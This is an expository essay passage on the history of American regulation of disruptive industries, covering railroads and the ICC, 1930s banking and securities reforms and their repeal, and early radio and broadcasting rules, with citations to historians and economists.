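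American railroads had about 30,000 miles of track by 1860. Measured from that year, adaptation took 27 years to produce the first federal law and 46 to produce the first effective one. For a few years after 1910, elected officials and their appointees did control what railroads could charge. Some historians, notably Albro Martin, think these officials kept rates too low and so deprived the railroads of investment.

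### Whom did the Act serve?

On the traditional account, Congress acted for farmers and small shippers against the railroads. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued instead, in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), that many railroad executives wanted federal regulation. Their pools kept failing, and they hoped regulation would end rate wars and protect them from hostile states. Kolko's account fits the Elkins Act of 1903 well. Railroads supported that law, which strengthened the ban on rebates, because large customers had been forcing them to grant rebates. His account fits the 1887 Act less well, since Congress banned the pools that railroads wanted to make legal.

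*Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1989) treats the 1887 Act as a compromise between the House and the Senate, where different interests were strong. Representative John Reagan of Texas wanted the courts to enforce strict bans on pools and short-haul discrimination. Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois proposed a commission and looser rules, which suited the railroads better. The final Act combined Reagan's bans with Cullom's commission, which could grant exceptions to the short-haul rule. In this account, both railroads and short-haul shippers benefited.

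Gilligan and colleagues tested their account by comparing House votes with the economic interests of each member's district. On July 30, 1886, the House voted 134 to 104 for Reagan's bill over Cullom's. Members from places with valuable farmland tended to support Reagan's bill. Members from places with more railroad capital or higher railroad profits tended to oppose it, as did those from north and west of Chicago, whose constituents benefited from cheap long-distance rates.

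In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1993) reanalyzed the votes and found that a member's general politics mattered more. They used votes on all subjects to score each member on two scales. One scale in effect measured how often the member sided with southern Democrats, and the other roughly separated farming from urban interests in the North.

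| How the votes are predicted | Reagan's bill or Cullom's, 1886 | Final passage, 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming everyone joined the majority | 56% | 83% |
| Economic interests of the district | 81% | 82% |
| Member's general politics | 92% | 84% |
| Both together | 96% | 84% |

The 1886 vote is more informative than the vote on final passage, where neither method does much better than assuming that everyone voted yes. Members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan by 57 to 4, while only 5 percent of voting New Englanders did. Northern investors increasingly owned southern railroads, and many southern members also opposed the gold standard and other policies that northern business favored. Poole and Rosenthal agree with Kolko that the *Wabash* decision did not cause the Act. Both chambers already wanted a law by then and disagreed only over its form.

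These votes count against the simplest version of Kolko's argument. Even on final passage, members from districts with profitable railroads were less likely to vote yes. But an industry that loses the vote on a law may still influence how officials apply it. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, a separate study of railroad share prices, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast conclude that public-interest and private-interest explanations are each incomplete and complement each other.

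The coalition for public control did not include everyone who used the railroads. In December 1884, as the House debated an earlier version of Reagan's bill, a 51 percent majority voted to allow "separate but equal" accommodations for Black passengers. The 1887 Act banned "undue or unreasonable prejudice" against any person, but the new commission ruled within a year that railroads could segregate passengers if the cars were equal. It did not order an end to segregation on interstate trains and buses until 1955, and it did not seriously enforce its rules against segregated bus travel until after the Freedom Rides of 1961, when activists defied segregation by riding buses through the South.

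### From controlling railroads to protecting carriers

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it was set up to control. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away), the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) argued that this had happened to the ICC, and he traced its decline to a change in its supporters. An agency needs political allies to protect its budget and powers. Farmers, shippers and reforming presidents supported the ICC at first, but they lost interest once it had curbed the worst abuses, while railroads still dealt with it every day. After the Transportation Act of 1920 gave the ICC the task of helping railroads earn a fair return, the railroads became its main defenders, and it increasingly favored them over their competitors.

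Huntington's explanation does not require bribery or even bad faith. It requires only that the public stop paying attention while the industry continues to.

The economist George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company can gain millions of dollars from a rule that excludes competitors, so it is willing to pay for lobbying and campaign donations. Each customer loses perhaps a few dollars and has little reason to learn about the rule, let alone fight it. Stigler tested this against the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them. Limits were stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances, the trips on which trucks competed with them most directly.

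Trucking is the best example of capture in the ICC's history. Trucks had ended many local railroad monopolies by the 1930s, because a farmer with a truck no longer depended on the nearest station. This was a reason to regulate railroads less, but Congress instead extended ICC regulation to interstate trucking with the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. Railroads had campaigned for the law, and some larger trucking firms supported it.

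Firms already in business could keep their routes, but a newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. Trucking companies also met in "rate bureaus" to agree on prices, and in 1948 Congress exempted these meetings from the antitrust laws. The ICC was now enforcing the kind of agreement that the 1887 Act had forbidden railroads to make.

Some farm products remained exempt from the regulation, which gave economists a comparison. In the 1950s courts ruled that the exemption covered dressed poultry and frozen fruit and vegetables. Department of Agriculture researchers found that trucking rates then fell by about a third for poultry and a fifth for the frozen produce. Shippers had apparently been paying the difference because of the regulation.

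### Deregulation

By the 1970s regulation was hurting the railroads too. They needed permission to abandon unprofitable lines and could not easily change their rates. Penn Central, the largest railroad in the Northeast, went bankrupt in 1970. President Jimmy Carter appointed commissioners who favored competition, and they began admitting more trucking firms. In 1980 Congress passed a second Motor Carrier Act, which made it much easier to enter the trucking business, and the Staggers Rail Act, which let railroads set most of their own rates and negotiate private contracts.

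After inflation, railroads' average charge for moving a ton one mile fell by more than half between 1981 and 2004. It later rose, but in the early 2020s it was still roughly 40 percent below the 1981 level, according to the railroads' trade association. Between 1980 and 2000, the large railroads' freight traffic grew by about 60 percent while their workforce shrank from about 458,000 to 168,000, so traffic per worker more than quadrupled. Deregulation does not explain all of these changes. Long trains of Wyoming coal are cheap to run and lowered the average rate. Large railroads also sold many branch lines to smaller companies, whose workers are not counted here.

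In trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers more than doubled in ten years. The economist Nancy Rose found that unionized drivers earned about 50 percent more than nonunion drivers under regulation, but less than 30 percent more after deregulation. Captured regulation had also protected these drivers' pay, and customers gained partly at their expense.

Stigler's theory explains the 1935 law better than the repeal. Trucking companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought hard in 1980 to keep their protection but lost to a coalition of shippers, economists and politicians from both parties. Elected officials were able to end capture even after it had lasted for decades.

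Congress abolished the ICC in 1995 and transferred its remaining duties to a smaller agency, the Surface Transportation Board. A shipper with only one railroad nearby can still ask the board for a lower rate, but generally only if the railroad charges more than 180 percent of the direct cost of the service. In the example above, the farmer's $45 rate is 300 percent of the $15 cost, so the farmer could bring a case. But rate cases are expensive, and few farmers bring them.

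### The independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The ICC lasted 108 years, and Congress copied its form many times. The National Labor Relations Board, the main regulators of finance and broadcasting, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, are all led by several members who serve fixed terms. The 1887 Act let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Congress gave many later commissions the same protection. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this protection for the FTC.

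President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 without claiming any of these causes, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, it concluded, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it.

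Both sides appealed to the public's interest in controlling its government. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when one elected person is responsible, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, traced the protection from dismissal back to the ICC and argued that some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". The ICC's history gives each some support. The protection did not keep the commission independent of the railroads and trucking firms, and in 1952 Huntington proposed moving its regulatory work into the Department of Commerce, where a member of the president's cabinet would guide policy. But a company that wants a favorable ruling may now need to win over only the president, who can replace commissioners who refuse.

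The decision directly covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are "on precarious legal footing". On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. The commissions still exist and keep their powers. Congress could require more members to be present for a decision, or require votes from both parties. It could also take back powers it delegated, but Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers.

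The ICC's successor, the Surface Transportation Board, faces the same uncertainty. Funk (2025) reported in *Trump fires Democratic member from transportation board* that Trump dismissed Robert Primus from the board in August 2025. The board had been split 2–2 between the parties and was about to consider the largest railroad merger ever proposed. Primus sued, and a judge put the claims about job protection on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. Two days after that decision, Eichelberger (2026) reported in *Fired Democratic US STB member continues fight against board, Fuchs, Trump* that Primus was continuing the case.

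## Did the financial reforms of the 1930s last?

In 1933 Congress rewrote the rules for American banking and securities in about three months, after needing 19 years to give the ICC effective power over railroad rates. Some of the 1933 rules still protect savers and investors. Congress repealed others between 1980 and 1999, after banks and their competitors had spent years finding ways around them.

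Finance counts as a disruptive technology partly because it relied on others. The stock ticker, a telegraph that printed share prices, came into use in 1867, and the telephone later let customers far from New York place orders within minutes. By 1929 about 1.5 million Americans had accounts with stockbrokers. Finance is also a technique in itself, and in the 1920s it developed faster than the law. Many people bought shares "on margin", paying perhaps a fifth of the price and borrowing the rest, so a 20 percent fall could wipe out everything they had put in. No federal law required a company to publish its accounts before selling shares.

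### The crash and the bank runs

Over October 28 and 29, 1929, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, lost 23 percent of its value. By July 1932 it was 89 percent below its peak.

Most Americans owned no shares, and bank failures directly hurt more of them than falling share prices did. The figures below come from *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998), published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which now insures deposits.

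| Year | Banks that suspended business | Depositors' losses | Losses as a share of all bank deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1929 (yearly average) | 635 | $63 million | 0.1–0.2% |
| 1930 | 1,350 | $237 million | 0.57% |
| 1931 | 2,293 | $390 million | 1.01% |
| 1932 | 1,453 | $168 million | 0.57% |
| 1933 | 4,000 | $540 million | 2.15% |

Bank failures from 1930 to 1933 equaled about 30 percent of the banks that existed at the end of 1929, according to *Banking Panics (1930–1933)*. Another encyclopedia article, *Banking Crisis of 1933*, reports that about nine million people had lost savings by March 1933. Most of them eventually got something back. The FDIC's figures imply that depositors in failed banks lost about 20 percent of their money on average.

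The bank failures of the 1920s had caused little alarm because most of the banks were small, rural and thought to be badly run. The Federal Reserve still took that view in 1930 and did little to supply banks with cash. In 1932 a new federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, began lending to banks, but Congress ordered it to publish the borrowers' names. Depositors thought a bank on the list must be weak and rushed to withdraw their money, so many banks stopped asking for loans.

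### The hundred days

By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, 1933, every state had closed its banks or limited withdrawals. Roosevelt closed all banks nationally two days later. On March 9 the House passed the Emergency Banking Act after 40 minutes of debate. Henry Steagall, the chairman of its banking committee, reportedly had the only copy in the chamber. The Senate passed the Act within hours. It let officials license sound banks to reopen and gave the government new ways to support them. Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on March 12, banks began to reopen the next day, and people stopped hoarding cash.

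The special session of Congress lasted a hundred days. Roosevelt signed the Securities Act on May 27 and the Banking Act on June 16.

Much of the work on the 1933 reforms had begun earlier. Federal Reserve History's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* dates the first version of the banking bill, by Senator Carter Glass, to January 1932. Members of Congress had introduced 150 proposals to insure or guarantee deposits since 1886. The crisis won the bills enough votes to pass, but Congress could not have produced such detailed bills so quickly if nobody had been working on them. The adaptation lag for federal securities law was 66 years, counting from the stock ticker's arrival in 1867.

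Ferdinand Pecora, a lawyer for the Senate banking committee, helped direct public anger at Wall Street. In February 1933 he questioned Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank. Mitchell had avoided income tax by selling shares to his wife at a loss, and the bank's securities company had sold Peruvian bonds to the public without mentioning its own staff's warnings about Peru. Mitchell resigned within days. In May the committee heard that J. P. Morgan Jr. and his partners had paid no income tax for 1931 or 1932.

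Of these reforms, deposit insurance owed the most to ordinary voters. Roosevelt, the Treasury secretary, Glass and the American Bankers Association all opposed it, and the association's president called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". According to the FDIC's history, public opinion overcame their opposition. Vice President John Garner also helped by interrupting a judge's impeachment trial in the Senate so that Senator Arthur Vandenberg could propose starting the insurance without a year's delay. The bankers' association asked its members to telegraph Roosevelt for a veto, but endorsed the temporary insurance plan ten months later.

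### How the reforms worked

A bank run can destroy a bank that could have repaid everyone. Suppose 1,000 people each have $1,000 in a bank, which holds $100,000 in cash and loans worth $1 million. The bank can cover every deposit if borrowers repay on time. But if everyone wants cash today, it must sell the loans quickly, perhaps for 70 percent of their value. It then has $800,000, so the first 800 people in line get all their money and the last 200 get nothing. Anyone who expects a run therefore has reason to join it, even if the bank is sound.

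Deposit insurance removes the reason to rush to withdraw money, because the last person in line gets the same amount as the first. If there is no run, the bank keeps its loans and the insurer pays nothing. The FDIC charged banks for this protection and examined them to limit its risk. Coverage began on January 1, 1934, at $2,500 per depositor and doubled that July. Eight states had tried similar schemes from 1908, but all had ended by 1930. An agricultural depression ruined most of them by hitting many of a state's banks at once. A national fund spread its risk over more places and industries.

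Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, along with 52 uninsured ones. Time magazine counted 26 insured failures in 1935 and 68 in 1936, and from 1943 to 1974 there were fewer than ten a year. Insurance was one of several causes. The FDIC itself pointed out in 1934 that the crisis had already eliminated many weak banks, that the government had put money into others and that the economy was recovering.

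The Banking Act also separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell new securities and trade them. People usually mean this separation when they say "Glass-Steagall." Supporters wanted to keep deposits out of speculation and to stop banks from selling customers the bonds of companies that owed the banks money. The second worry may have been exaggerated. In 1994 the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found that bonds sold by commercial banks' securities companies in the 1920s had defaulted less often than similar bonds sold by independent investment banks.

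The Securities Act required companies to disclose their finances, business and management before offering securities to the public, and let buyers sue over false statements. Officials did not judge whether an investment was wise. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce this law, supervise stock exchanges and collect regular reports from listed companies.

Finally, Congress banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap interest on savings, to stop banks from competing for deposits with rates they could pay only by taking risks. The first cap, under a rule called Regulation Q, was 3 percent from November 1933. EBSCO's *Banking Act of 1933 Reorganizes the American Banking System* describes this as well above what most banks paid, so at first it had little effect on them.

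### How the rules eroded

The interest caps began to matter when inflation rose. In 1981 short-term government debt at times paid more than 15 percent, while banks could pay only 5.25 percent on an ordinary savings account. Large depositors had long been able to hold dollars in London, where the caps did not apply. From the early 1970s smaller savers could use money market funds, which pooled their money to buy government debt and short-term loans to companies. Savers could withdraw from a fund almost as easily as from a bank, but they legally owned shares rather than deposits, so neither the interest caps nor deposit insurance applied. The funds' assets grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to $186 billion four years later.

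Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the caps on deposit interest rates, which by then mostly hurt banks and the small savers who stayed with them. But savings and loan associations had lent to home buyers for decades at low fixed rates and could not afford to pay depositors much more. Congress and state governments let them try riskier business. Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit to $100,000, so depositors had little reason to care what the associations did with the money. More than 1,000 of them failed between 1986 and 1995, at a cost to taxpayers of about $124 billion. Opponents of deposit insurance had warned in 1933 that it would remove the penalties for bad management, and in this case they were largely right.

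Regulators weakened Glass-Steagall before Congress repealed it. The law barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in selling securities, but did not define "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's affiliate could earn up to 5 percent of its revenue from otherwise forbidden business. It raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. In 1998 Citicorp, a large bank, merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned an investment bank. Under the existing law, the new company, Citigroup, would have had to sell some of its businesses within a few years. In 1999 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to change the law so that one parent company could own a bank, an insurer and an investment bank.

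Congress also removed restrictions that did not come from the 1930s. A 1994 law let banks open branches across state lines, which probably made them safer, because a bank with branches in many places depends less on any one local economy. Canada had a few national banks and no bank failures during the Depression.

A law passed in 2000 kept the SEC and the futures regulator from overseeing most privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In 1998 Brooksley Born, then head of the futures regulator, had raised the possibility of regulating them, but the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected. One kind of derivative, the credit default swap, pays out if a borrower defaults. It works much like insurance, but sellers did not have to set money aside for claims as insurers do.

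### Regulation and bankers' pay

Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared pay in finance with pay in other private, nonfarm work from 1909 to 2006. Finance workers earned over 50 percent more on average until 1933. The gap then shrank and had almost disappeared by 1980, but by the early 2000s it was back to its early 1930s level. Differences in education explain only part of this. Finance workers earned 42 percent more than expected for their education in 1933, 3 percent less in 1980 and 51 percent more in 2005. Philippon and Reshef attribute about half of the recent premium to the greater risk in finance careers.

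The study measured regulation with an index based on limits on bank branches, the separation of commercial from investment banking, caps on interest rates, and the separation of banks from insurers. It tested whether a change in the index over five years predicted a change in relative pay over the next five. Deregulation alone accounted for 23 percent of the changes in pay and 40 percent of the changes in education. With other factors added, such as new share offerings, corporate defaults and foreign investment, the result for education held up, but the result for pay shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

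Computers alone do not explain the pattern, since finance began buying them heavily in the 1960s and pay did not rise until after 1980. Financial crises do not automatically lead to tighter rules and lower pay either. Congress tightened regulation after 1929 but loosened it after the troubles of the late 1970s. Still, a century of data from one country contains only one large tightening and one large loosening, which is too little to determine how much of the change in pay was due to regulation. Philippon and Reshef do not claim to know whether the highly paid work was useful to society.

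From 1970 to 2005, the wage gap between workers near the very top and those near the bottom grew, and the rise in finance pay accounts for about 15 percent of that growth.

### Did the repeal cause the crisis of 2008?

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and investors lost confidence in securities backed by mortgages. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, and unemployment reached 10 percent the next year.

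People who blame the repeal point to Citigroup, which needed $45 billion of government capital. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that the repeal also brought the risk-taking culture of investment banks into ordinary banking. Living New Deal's *Banking Act of 1933 (or “Glass-Steagall Act”)* quotes two men who had pushed for the repeal and later regretted it, former Citigroup head Sanford Weill and former Merrill Lynch head David Komansky.

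But most of the firms at the center of the crisis could have gotten into trouble without the repeal. Lehman and Bear Stearns were investment banks without large deposit businesses. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, made bad home loans, which Glass-Steagall had always allowed. AIG, an insurer, sold credit default swaps and needed government commitments of up to $182 billion. The repeal also made some rescues easier by letting commercial banks buy failing investment banks. It probably made Citigroup's losses more dangerous, but it was not a main cause of the crisis.

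The 2000 law is more closely connected to AIG's collapse. The worst runs happened where the rules of the 1930s had never applied, such as at money market funds, which paid savers more than banks could because they did without deposit insurance. After Lehman failed in 2008, a large fund that had lent to it could no longer repay investors in full. Investors rushed to leave similar funds, and the Treasury had to guarantee them.

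### Dodd-Frank and the bank failures of 2023

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was the largest financial reform since the 1930s. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and required many derivatives to go through clearinghouses, which collect money in advance to cover losses. Its Volcker rule limited banks' trading for their own profit. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision, including yearly stress tests, in which officials estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The act also permanently raised the deposit insurance limit to $250,000.

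In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The head of Silicon Valley Bank had urged Congress to raise it. Five years later his bank, with about $209 billion in assets, became the second-largest ever to fail. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and about 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, many of them using phones and computers, whereas Washington Mutual's customers had withdrawn $16.7 billion over nine days in 2008.

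Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic in May. The government protected every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those far above the insurance limit, and later charged other banks for the cost. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, and then the weaker rules after 2018. Defenders of the 2018 law reply that examiners had already found serious problems at the bank, and that recent stress tests had not assumed a sharp rise in interest rates. Both points are fair, but the Federal Reserve also found that the looser rules had made supervisors less willing to press the bank.

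Regulators then proposed, in 2023, raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer lose anything. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal. In November 2025, under President Trump, regulators instead relaxed a rule that makes the largest banks hold capital in proportion to their total assets. In March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 proposal and offered a new one, which R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Federal Reserve's bank supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

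The Federal Reserve is also changing its stress tests. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) says the aim is more transparency and steadier capital requirements. But banks that know the test in advance may arrange their business to pass it, which would make a good result less reassuring.

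The consumer bureau has fared worse. In February 2025 its acting director ordered the staff to stop most work, and that July Congress nearly halved the maximum funding the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve.

### Why some reforms lasted

Deposit insurance has grown since 1934. The original limit of $2,500 would be worth roughly $60,000 today, less than a quarter of the present limit. Savers can see what the insurance does for them, so a politician who tried to abolish it would anger millions of voters. Banks want it too, because it brings them cheap and stable deposits.

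Mandatory disclosure has also lasted, partly because honest companies can raise money more cheaply when investors trust their accounts. But companies can avoid much of it by selling securities privately, mostly to institutions and wealthy people. The SEC estimated that such exempt sales raised $2.7 trillion in 2019, compared with $1.2 trillion from registered ones.

The interest caps and Glass-Steagall had few such defenders. Both kept firms from doing profitable business, so every firm had a reason to look for a way around them, and firms that found one took customers from those that didn't. The public benefited from a lower risk of crisis, but this was hard to see while no crisis came. By the time banks asked Congress to repeal each rule, it no longer worked well, and few voters objected.

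The reforms that lasted mainly protect people's money. Depositors have no vote on how a bank uses their savings, and deposit insurance gives them little reason to threaten to withdraw those savings. They depend on examiners to watch the bank, and on elected officials to keep the examiners' powers strong between crises.

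## How was broadcasting brought under public rules?

American radio stations asked Congress to regulate them, unlike the bankers who fought deposit insurance in 1933. Regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and Congress passed an effective law in February 1927. The adaptation lag was only about seven years, largely because stations lost their own audiences when they interfered with each other.

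### The interference of 1926

A radio station sends its programs on a carrier wave at a particular frequency. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, a receiver picks up both. If their frequencies differ slightly, the receiver also produces a tone whose frequency equals the difference, so with stations at 1,000 and 1,001 kilohertz, listeners hear a steady whistle of 1,000 cycles per second. The American broadcast band had room for 96 channels spaced 10 kilohertz apart. Distant stations could share a channel by day, but at night their signals traveled much farther and could interfere.

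Under a 1912 law, the secretary of commerce issued radio licenses. Herbert Hoover, who held that post for most of the 1920s, also assigned frequencies and hours. After Zenith's station moved to a frequency that Hoover had left to Canada, a federal court in Illinois ruled in April 1926 that the law gave him no power to make these assignments. The Justice Department agreed in July, and Hoover stopped making them. Almost 200 new stations had begun broadcasting by the following February, while existing ones changed frequency or increased their power as they liked. In many places listeners heard whistles and overlapping voices.

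### Licenses and the public interest

The Radio Act of 1927 created the five-member Federal Radio Commission to decide which stations could broadcast, at what power and during what hours. Nobody could own a frequency. The commission could license a station for up to three years, and only if the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a standard Congress adapted from railroad and utility regulation. The Communications Act of 1934 kept this standard and transferred the work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took over the regulation of telephones and telegraphs from the Interstate Commerce Commission.

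Both Acts banned censorship. Officials could not stop a program in advance, but they could consider past programs when a license came up for renewal. In 1930 the commission refused to renew the license of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who prescribed his own medicines on the air to listeners he had never examined. In 1931 it refused Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who attacked Catholics, Jews and local officials. The courts upheld both decisions. Brinkley's listeners were probably safer without his advice, but the Shuler decision meant a station could lose its license over its owner's attacks on public officials.

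### The BBC

Britain prevented interference by allowing only one broadcaster. Radio manufacturers founded the British Broadcasting Company in 1922, and each household with a receiver paid ten shillings a year for a license. In January 1927 a public corporation, the BBC, replaced the company. It operated under a royal charter, which set out its duties for a fixed number of years. The BBC kept its monopoly of television until 1955 and of legal radio on the British mainland until 1973.

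British listeners paid for the BBC through a license fee but had no direct say in the service. The fee freed the BBC from advertisers, and its programs did not need ministers' approval. But ministers set the fee and the terms for renewing the BBC's charter, so the BBC has reason not to provoke them. During the General Strike of 1926, some ministers wanted to commandeer the company. John Reith, its head, avoided this partly by keeping the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air. Reith wrote in his diary that the government knew "they can trust us not to be really impartial."

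### Who lost in 1934

Many early American stations belonged to universities, churches and unions. In *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), the historian Robert McChesney describes how the Federal Radio Commission's 1928 reassignment of frequencies favored commercial stations. The commission often gave nonprofit stations low power, limited them to daytime hours, or made them share a frequency with a commercial rival. Defending a license could mean paying for lawyers and trips to Washington. Educational institutions had obtained 202 licenses by the end of 1936, but only 38 were still in use.

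In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving a quarter of all channels for educational, religious, farm, labor and other nonprofit groups. The Senate rejected their amendment 42 to 23. Congress instead told the new FCC to study the idea, and the FCC advised against it in January 1935.

McChesney argues that the public never chose commercial radio. In his account, the networks and their trade association lobbied hard, gave politicians free airtime and persuaded Congress to settle the matter with little public debate. The reformers were also divided over whether to seek reserved channels or a national public system, and the Chicago Federation of Labor largely stopped fighting once its own station had won better terms. Their amendment would have let nonprofit stations sell airtime to support themselves, so opponents could say it would just add more advertising. Millions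 of people enjoyed commercial programs, though few had heard an alternative with comparable money or power.

The reformers got part of what they wanted later. The FCC reserved FM radio channels for education in 1945 and television channels in 1952.

### Could property rights have done the job?

Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, argued that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Frequencies are scarce, but so are land and labor, and the government does not hold hearings to allocate them. He attributed the chaos in radio in 1926 to the lack of enforceable rights to frequencies. If the government defined and sold such rights, owners could trade them, and officials would have no reason to judge programs.

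Suppose one station could earn an extra $50,000 a year by raising its power, but the stronger signal would cost its neighbor $30,000. If the neighbor has a right to a clear signal, the first station can buy permission for $40,000, and both gain. If the first station has the right to raise its power, the neighbor will not offer enough to stop it. The power goes up either way. If the neighbor would instead lose $70,000, the power stays low whoever holds the right. The initial right decides who pays, but as long as bargaining costs little, it does not change how the stations use the frequency. Coase wanted to get the most value from the spectrum, not the least interference (Essential Scholars, 2023).

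When Coase presented the idea of private rights to frequencies to the FCC in 1959, a commissioner asked, "Is this all a big joke?" But in November 1926 an Illinois judge had already ordered a new station to stop drowning out the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, reasoning that the *Tribune* had acquired a right to the frequency by using it first. The next month Congress required broadcasters to give up any claim to own a frequency.

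Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, reply that Congress had a political purpose that Coase overlooked. Lawmakers feared that a few companies would control a medium that strongly influenced voters. Coase's system would protect owners from officials, but it would give no say to people who could not afford a station. Advertisers paid for the programs, so a frequency's price reflected what an audience was worth to them rather than what the programs were worth to listeners.

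The United States later applied much of Coase's argument to mobile phones. It began auctioning wireless licenses in 1994, and Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimate that switching to auctions had avoided about $17 billion in losses to society. But they add that policy stopped well short of full property rights. Established television stations never had to buy their frequencies from the government, and they must still renew their licenses.

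### The Fairness Doctrine

In 1949 the FCC set out what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. It required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard, though not equal time. Under a related rule, a station that broadcast an attack on someone's character had to offer that person time to respond.

In 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for Cook's side. It reasoned that because there were more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, a license holder had no right to monopolize one, and the interests of viewers and listeners were "paramount". In 1974 the Court unanimously struck down a similar right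 of reply for newspapers.

Ordinary people could sometimes use these rules. In Jackson, Mississippi, Black residents whom the state had long kept from voting helped take a television license away from a powerful local company. Its station, WLBT, had kept supporters of civil rights off the air. The FCC at first held that viewers had no right to contest the station's license, but a federal court disagreed in 1966 and canceled the license in 1969.

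Politicians used the doctrine too. Former CBS News president Fred Friendly reported in 1976 that Democrats had organized and paid for complaints in the 1960s to "challenge and harass" right-wing stations, hoping the stations would find political programs too expensive to continue.

The FCC abolished the Fairness Doctrine in August 1987. It argued that cable and new stations had given people many more sources of information, and that the doctrine led cautious stations to avoid controversial topics. Congress had voted that June to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

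Critics blame the end of the fairness doctrine in 1987 for partisan media, and the timing seems to support them, since Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national in 1988. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that news and talk formats grew rapidly on radio after 1987, which supports the FCC's view that the doctrine had discouraged such programs. But AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. Keeping the doctrine for broadcasters would have left much of today's partisan television untouched, because it did not cover cable channels such as Fox News, which began in 1996.

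### Radio for and against democracy

Two studies have measured how radio affected elections between the world wars by comparing places with strong and weak reception. Reception depended partly on hills and other accidents of geography, so researchers can look for differences in voting that radio caused. The method assumes that, after adjusting for other local conditions, these places would have voted alike without radio.

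*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes how German governments controlled political broadcasting. From 1929 they used radio for news that favored them and mostly kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, his party used the same stations to campaign in the election of March 5.

| Election | Who controlled political radio | Nazi share of the vote | Estimated effect of radio on Nazi support |
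|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Democratic government | 18.3% | Slowed its growth |
| July 1932 | Conservative government | 37.3% | Slowed its growth |
| March 1933 | Nazi-led government | 43.9% | Reversed the earlier loss |

Radio slowed the Nazis but did not stop them. Their vote more than doubled between 1930 and 1932. In an earlier version of the study, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that a single month of Nazi control of radio cancelled the effect of previous broadcasts. The government had made the takeover easier in 1932 by removing the remaining private owners and centralizing control.

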